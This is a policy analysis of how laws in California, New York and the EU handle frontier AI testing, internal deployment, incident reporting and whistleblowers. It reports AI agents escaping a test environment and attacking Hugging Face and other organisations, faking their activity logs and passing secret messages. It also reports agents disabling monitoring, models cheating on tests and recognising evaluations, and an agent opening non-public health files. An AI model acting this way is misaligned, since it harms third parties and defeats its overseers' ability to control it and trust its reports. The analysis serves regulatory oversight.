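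In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators from outside the company employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that promise. These evaluators would see a company's work more closely than other outside auditors. Over months inside the company, they could notice a jump in capabilities during training, question the staff who chose the tests and see results that never reach a published report. They might also become too friendly with the staff to criticise them. No law defines the role, so the companies' contracts will determine who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they can warn the government without permission.

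| Arrangement | Status | Who pays | Who selects | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the EU Code | Voluntary code, which companies can use to show compliance with the Act | Normally the developer | The developer | The AI Office, through the model report |
| Illinois SB 315 audit | Enacted law; audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The company sees it all; the state and the public see a redacted version |
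| California SB 813 assessment | Enacted law, but no developer has to use it | The assessed company may pay | The company, from a pool the state approves | No duty to publish it or send it to the state |
| External audit under the White House Accord | Voluntary | No public funding; in practice the company | The company | The board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

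Under the first four arrangements, no public body chooses the auditor for a particular company. A stronger design would let the state assign auditors from an approved pool and collect the fees from developers. SB 813 will create such a pool, which California could use to adopt this design. Congress is also considering independent checks, and one federal draft would have a government body license the verifiers.

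### Whether the tests are good enough for a legal duty

Even an honest, well-paid and independent evaluator needs a reliable test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the measurement problem has become.

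METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

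In June 2026, METR published three values for Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task as intended. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and stricter scoring gives a lower value. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest.

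A law might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. Sol would be well below that threshold under one scoring rule and well above it under the other two. None of the rules is obviously wrong. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. For a regulator worried about loss of control, frequent cheating may matter more than the time horizon.

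METR's suite also contains few very long tasks, so METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and two of Sol's three values are far above that. If a suite had only ten tasks of a certain length, changing the score of one would move the success rate by ten percentage points. When a model completes nearly everything in the suite, the curve has to extend beyond the tasks tested. Long tasks are expensive to write and to check against human performance, so test designers tend to fall behind when models improve fastest.

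Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. During an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

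The OpenAI figure is more than a year old and comes from one experimental run, so it does not give the rate for today's models. A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. But researchers commonly measure awareness by looking for it in a model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing so. The problem persisted in 2026. METR concluded in August that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

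Evaluation awareness undermines some tests more than others. A test of whether a model deceives its users loses much of its value if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. A test of whether it can break into a protected system is less affected, because success proves that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have lacked the ability or the right tools, or might have held back.

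### What "adequate" testing could mean in law

These problems make it hard to enforce a law that only demands "adequate" testing, because a company could choose the most favourable scoring rule and defend it with respectable arguments. The EU's reference to the state of the art is somewhat better, because it stops a company from using methods that everyone else has abandoned. But when the best available tests are weak, a company can meet that standard and still know little about its model.

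A workable duty would therefore specify how a company must test and report, and rely less on a single passing score. The company would have to:

- report the results under each reasonable scoring rule, not only the most flattering one;
- disclose how often the model cheated or appeared to recognise the test;
- give outside evaluators the records of individual runs, so that they can check the scoring;
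- test the model with the tools and software that customers or staff will use;
- repeat the tests after an unexpected gain in ability or a major change to those tools.

An auditor could check most of this list, so a compliance audit would be much more useful than it is when a framework requires only "appropriate" tests. The law would also need to specify what happens when the results conflict. After a capability jump, the sensible rule is to apply the stronger safeguards until better tests justify removing them. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August.

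Legislators need not wait for better science before they require any tests, because imperfect tests still find some dangers, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. Without those tests, the company would have had much less reason to delay the release or tighten its security, and nobody outside it would have had a warning.

The stronger worry is that people will read too much into a clean result. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a certain dangerous ability, and a test detects it half the time and never raises a false alarm. The test flags 5 models and passes 95, of which 5 are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If models learn to recognise the test and it detects only a fifth of the dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

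Even the weaker test in this example would identify 2 dangerous models out of 10 before release, so it is worth requiring when the possible harm is large. But passing it should not allow a company to drop its other safeguards. A legislature can sensibly require testing now, provided that passing does not count as proof of safety or protect the company from later claims.

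## Models still inside the company

A developer has to build a model before anyone can test it, so every capability jump happens inside the company first. The staff then usually use the model in their own work. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. It also cites METR's May 2026 estimate that the best models inside the companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

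Internal use covers everything a developer does with its own model, whether before a release or instead of one. An employee might ask the model to fix some code, or the model might plan and run experiments for days with little supervision. The model can do harm in these roles without being released, because it may have access to the company's source code and computers. Anyone who steals its weights also gets a model without the safeguards that the company would have added before a release.

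Several of the duties described so far, such as California's transparency report and the EU's model report, are due only when a model is released, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to meet them. The company may have a commercial reason to keep it private, since a model that speeds up research could be worth more as an advantage over competitors than as a product.

### What California requires for internal use

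SB 53 is unusual because it covers internal use expressly. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not deploy a model by letting its own staff use it. The California Legislature therefore wrote separate duties for large developers, whose published frameworks must describe how they:

- assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
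- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, whether by outsiders or by staff;
- review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

The act does not define "extensively". A company could regard use by ten researchers as limited, even if they have given the model control of thousands of chips. The danger depends less on the number of users than on what the model can access and how closely people watch it. A careful framework would therefore require a review before a model gets certain permissions, such as the ability to change the company's code without human approval.

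Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. A company might send a summary on 1 January, start using a much stronger model internally the next day and release it two months later. The next summary would be due on 1 April, so the office might not learn about the risks of internal use until a month after the public got the model. On a six-month schedule, the delay would be four months.

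The act also calls for written updates "as appropriate". A company that had just discovered a jump would struggle to justify not sending one, but it has no deadline for doing so. The office receives only a summary, and the act does not let it order a company to stop using a model described in it. Still, without the summaries the state would have no regular information about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

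### The research exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act has no equally clear rule. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 97, in the preamble, the duties for general-purpose models begin once a company places them on the market.

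Pistillo argues that the Act often covers even a model that never leaves the company. A model has limited use until staff connect it to tools, data and computers, and the Act calls the result an AI system. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. According to Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service has also placed the model on the market. So if an American developer's staff in a European office start using an unreleased model through an internal coding tool, the duties for that model could begin the same day.

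But under an exception in Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo points out that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. That example makes sense only when read together with the exception. A model that screens job applicants affects people's rights, so the duties would apply to it, while a model that only tidies up internal documents would probably be exempt. A model that does AI research is harder to classify, because its work may be essential to a product the company will sell next year but not to anything it sells today.

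A company might not avoid the Act by keeping a model away from its European staff, because the Act also covers systems outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it. If an internal research system in California produces a new training method and colleagues in a European office apply it, the Act arguably covers that system. Pistillo treats the question as open and concedes that the broadest reading stretches the ordinary meaning of placing something on the market.

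The rules are clearer for models that a company intends to sell. Companies that signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice promised to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also promised to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. These promises are hard to reconcile with an exemption for all testing before release. A court could do so by exempting individual experiments but holding a company that later sells the model responsible for how it managed the risks of developing it. A company that never sold the model would then have no such responsibility.

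### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under test at two companies attacked real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and disclosed this before the end of the month. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

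On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the breaches to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. The tests were meant to run in a simulated environment but had access to the real internet.

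Hugging Face and the three organisations suffered the harm, although none had agreed to take part in a test. They did not have to be customers to be harmed, so restrictions on customers' use of a model could not have protected them. Any safeguard the companies planned to add at release would have come too late.

Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Whether they were legally required to report the incidents depends on how each law defines an incident.

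In California, a large developer could hardly leave the break-ins out of its next assessment of internal use, because they are evidence that a model can evade its developer's control.

### The dispute over whether the Act covers testing

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could investigate companies and enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Both companies therefore have an extra argument against any penalty for the break-ins, which happened before that date.

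The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of the new powers but did not name the recipients.

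In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

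Some lawyers think the Commission has no case because the Act exempts testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico published the reply in Italian).

The official's position is sensible as policy but hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has put its model on the market or into service, and a company does not supply a model to anyone when the model escapes. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the Act excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that term for temporary, approved tests outside the laboratory with human participants. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned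 no such tests. At most, the exclusion suggests that legislators exempted other testing because they expected it to stay in the laboratory.

The Commission has better arguments. If Anthropic had already released one of the models when it ran the tests, the pre-market exemption would not cover that model. Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to managing risks during development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this argument, the company would have breached its duty by preparing poorly, and the escape would only be evidence of that.

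For future models, the official's test would mean that the Act starts to apply only after containment has failed, so the Commission could not check a test environment beforehand. A duty to assess risks during development would let the Commission ask for the company's containment plans before anything went wrong.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

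On 4 December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of that date, it had not announced any proceedings or imposed a penalty, so the scope of the testing exemption remained unsettled.

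### AI that builds its successor

The break-ins came to light partly because an outside victim noticed one of them. If a company used a model to automate its own research, outsiders might notice nothing. The model would help design a better one, which would do the next round of research faster, and capabilities could jump several times without the company releasing a model.

Parts of this process already exist. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve has made it more efficient to train the language models it runs on, as Pistillo notes. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. It did not report a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

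A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why these two findings are compatible. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half the work. If AI also finished larger shares instantly, the speed-up would be 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%.

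The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that tasks follow one another and that the total amount of work stays the same. People also supervise the share of work that Claude "leads", and experiments take time on scarce chips however fast the model works. Still, the formula shows that a company could automate much of its research with only modest gains in speed, then speed up abruptly as it automated the rest.

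Suppose a California developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model takes over most of the company's AI research, and the company releases nothing new. The table shows what current rules would require of the company.

| Rule | Does it apply without a release? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | Yes | Follow its own published procedures for internal use, including a review before extensive use, and for protecting the weights |
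| SB 53, summaries to the state | Yes | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on its own reasonable schedule |
| SB 53, transparency report | No | Nothing until it deploys the model |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | If the Act applies, notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| US federal testing scheme | Voluntary | Nothing |

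The company would not need anyone's permission to let a model run its research, nor would it have to tell the public. These rules do not limit how fast the company may go or require a person to approve each new model. The most specific restrictions would be those in the company's own framework. Pistillo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all set thresholds for AI that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. SB 53 does not require any particular response when a model crosses such a threshold.

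The three-month interval would also be much too long. At ten times the normal pace, the company would make two and a half years of ordinary progress between one summary and the next. By the time an official read the latest summary, the model it described might be several generations old.

Automated research could take the company's newest model out of California's rules. If the first model found a way to train models with a quarter of the compute, an equally large advance might take only 5 × 10^25 operations. A successor trained from scratch with that much compute would be the company's most capable model but not a frontier model under SB 53, so the duty to summarise the risks of internal use would not apply to it. The successor would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but that matters only if the Act applies to unreleased models.

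A start-up without revenue would usually owe California neither a framework nor summaries, however much of its research it automated.

The EU's research exemption has a similar weakness. A company that used its model to write contracts or handle payroll, as well as for research, could not claim that scientific research was the model's sole purpose. A company that used it only to build better AI would have a stronger claim, even though that use worries people most. The Commission could answer that improving a commercial product is not *scientific* research, which is convincing if the company plans to sell the results but less so if it says it has no such plans.

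Even if the Act applied, the Commission would have to find out about the model and get access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, Commission officials met with the company four or five times without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body that had tested the model directly. Unlike Mythos, a fully internal model would have no outside users who could describe it.

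Regulators have begun to look at the problem. According to Uuk, the AI Office briefed its Advisory Forum on 16 November about the automation of AI research. Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address.

The simplest improvement would be to have some duties begin with a model's first extensive internal use. The company would notify a regulator confidentially, assess the danger and show that its containment worked before giving the model broad permissions. It would then report again after each large gain in ability instead of waiting for a fixed date. The rule would have to cover successor models that need less compute and companies without revenue.

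Developers can reasonably reply that they need freedom to test dangerous models, since testing is how they learn that a model is dangerous. Rules for biological laboratories deal with the same tension by requiring stronger containment for more dangerous pathogens, without deciding which experiments are worth doing. AI regulators could likewise require a secure environment for testing hacking skills, for example, and leave the choice of tests to the researchers.

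A rule on automated research itself would be harder to write. The "speed limits" that Amodei proposed in November would need a measure, which outsiders could check, of how far AI had taken over the research. Anthropic's 26% is not yet such a measure, because the company's own models helped to produce it and another company could define "leads" differently. Until a better measure exists, regulators could more easily check specific facts, such as whether a person approved the last training run and which systems the model could change without human approval.

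## Incident reports and whistleblowers

The periodic summaries of internal risk that California requires are too infrequent to alert the state quickly to an accident. Legislators therefore added separate duties to report incidents, with deadlines of days or hours. How much these duties help depends mostly on what counts as an incident and on whether the company notices it.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
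|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
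| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | The same |

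Under the Code, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

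It makes sense that a cyberattack has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, because a quick report can help other organisations block an attack that is still spreading, but it can't undo a death.

An incident report in California needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The state keeps individual reports out of public records, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names.

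### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
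- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If criminals stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the weights clause would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured. The 24-hour deadline doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

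Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the narrowing of some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had also weakened the duty to report hacking.

### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

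At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the July attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four clauses support his conclusion, but the deception clause is much less clear.

| Part of the definition | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Weights clause | Not met, since nobody has reported a death or injury |
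| Catastrophe clause | An unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control: met. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage: not met |
| Loss-of-control clause | Loss of control: met on most accounts. Death or injury: not met |
| Deception clause: deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably met |
| Deception clause: outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable, but probably met |
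| Deception clause: materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which deceives anyone who reads them. METR published its findings on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, so the most relevant public evidence was not available at the hearing.

The attack did happen during an evaluation. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying the models were "being internally tested on a benchmark of cyber capabilities". But the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If any evaluation qualified, a company could avoid reporting almost any deception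 by a model as long as some test was under way.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Hundreds of agents had escaped together and attacked a real company, which suggests that a larger attack is possible. A company could answer that the agents were after information about a test and came nowhere near causing $1 billion in damage. Outsiders also can't settle the preliminary question of whether the models exceeded 10^26 operations and so were frontier models at all.

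Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects even to the phrase "loss of human control". Common Dreams reported that she thinks it confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function in a task the AI was told to do. Her point matters for deciding how to prevent such attacks, but less for reporting them, since the victim needs to know about a break-in whatever caused it.

If the deception clause did apply, OpenAI's 15 days to report probably ran from 20 July, when it found that its agents were likely responsible, to 4 August. The company had announced the attack publicly by then, so the state lost little. A later case may fit the clause better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.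 If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

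No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Because there was no known death or injury, California's duty applied only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the deception clause describes. New York's act was not yet in force. In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and it is doubtful that the EU's rules extend to an incident in Australia.

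Australian privacy law's data-breach scheme puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information. If the files contained such information and the breach was likely to cause serious harm, the duty would have fallen on the agency responsible for the portal, which could not report a breach it didn't know about.

If these deadlines had applied, OpenAI's notice would have missed New York's 72-hour limit and the Code's five-day limit, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

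OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover what its agent had done, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only the second delay. To reduce the first, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents.

OpenAI has asked for such a rule. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This would cover cases like the Medicare portal even if no one was injured, at least if the agent was being trained or evaluated at the time.

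There were other cases besides the Medicare portal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It lists foreign government databases with sensitive health information among the targets. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack and learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

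Regulators in Brussels have had similar trouble. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies do send incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has sometimes learned of incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The EU defines incidents more broadly and sets shorter deadlines than California, so her remarks suggest that those two improvements would not be enough.

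SB 53 lets California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or the organisation whose computers the model entered. Requiring companies to tell the victim within a few days would probably do more immediate good than requiring another report to a regulator, because the victim can fix the vulnerability and check what is missing. Even without a legal requirement, a company has a strong ethical duty to tell the victim, since its own agent caused the problem.

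### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation collects reports of near misses partly because of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

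In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs it because people are more willing to report to an agency that can't punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Separate rules require reports of certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt.

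A simple calculation shows why this matters for AI. Suppose each escape by an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of injuring someone. The chance that 80 escapes injure nobody is

(1 − 1/200)^80 ≈ 0.67

Suppose each escape by an AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance of injuring someone. A regulator that hears only about injuries would then have about a two-in-three chance of hearing nothing after 80 escapes, and might conclude that developers had their agents under control. Nobody knows the real rate, but reports of near misses are one of the few ways to estimate it.

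No AI statute in force imposes a general duty to report near misses. California's deception clause covers one kind of near miss, and the EU's Article 55 applies only when actual harm has occurred, though that includes harm to property and rights as well as people. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He wrote the bill and so is not neutral, but its wording supports his view.

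California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report that describes a possible public registry of AI incidents, similar to those for aviation and medicines, according to a law firm's summary (Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* now says the state still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

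A reporting rule need not flood regulators with trivial reports. The complaint alleges about 80 incidents, which is a manageable number, and the rule could exclude failures that stayed inside the test environment. The confidentiality that SB 53 already provides would reduce the risk of reports revealing weaknesses to attackers.

A greater difficulty is that a company may fear its reports will be used as evidence against it. In its lawsuit, California cites OpenAI's October disclosure about its monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer.

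Copying aviation's waiver unchanged would be too generous. It protects people who made an honest mistake, but a developer that keeps running the same tests after repeated escapes is knowingly taking a risk. A better rule would reduce or waive the state's penalty for a first failure if the company reported it fully and promptly, keep penalties for concealing or repeating failures, and leave victims free to sue.

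### Whom California protects for speaking up

Incident reports depend on a company's willingness to report itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model, but it is right about how much enforcement depends on staff who speak up.

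SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and excludes a payroll clerk. An engineer who maintains the test computers might be the first to notice that an agent has escaped, but would have to argue that managing this risk was part of the job.

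Under SB 53, a covered employee may report information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The developer may not punish such a report or use a contract to prevent it. These protections do not cover reports to journalists.

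Whistleblowers will often find it easier to report a violation than to prove a danger. A large developer violates the act if it departs from its own safety framework, so a tester who sees managers skip a promised test can report that without predicting a catastrophe. The enacted text covers reports of any violation of the act, although the San Francisco Public Press described the protected subjects more narrowly, in terms of injury, death or a dangerous rogue AI.

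Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel through which employees can report what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

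The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a tester warns the Attorney General in March, and the company dismisses her in April for what it calls poor work. She has to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for independent reasons, so she wins if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and order the company to pay her legal fees.

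SB 53's whistleblower protection leaves out most of a developer's staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators removed contractors from it in the final amendments. The omission is serious because outside firms do some of the most sensitive testing. SB 53 would not protect a testing company's employee who warned the state that a supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet.

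California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, still protects other employees who report suspected violations of law. It helps them less when the danger they report is legal. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, so an employee outside the safety team who warned the state about such a release might have no violation to report.

### The EU's rules and the federal bill

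Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees and former workers. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. They can also go to the press in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public or an authority has failed to act in time.

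The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered a disadvantage at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. Where the Act imposes no duty, as may be true of some internal research, California's protection for reports of danger could be broader. The directive works through national laws, so someone employed in San Francisco may not be able to use it.

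The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has not become law. It would protect employees and contractors, whether or not they work on safety. It would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, and employers could not use contracts to make workers waive these rights. Outside testers, whom SB 53 does not protect, would benefit most from the bill.

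## When a company's own safety promises bind it

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which makes some of the company's promises legal duties. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This defence does not cover the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a company misreads its own framework, leaves out a safeguard and announces that it has complied. The announcement may be lawful if the mistake was honest and reasonable, but leaving out the safeguard is still a violation.

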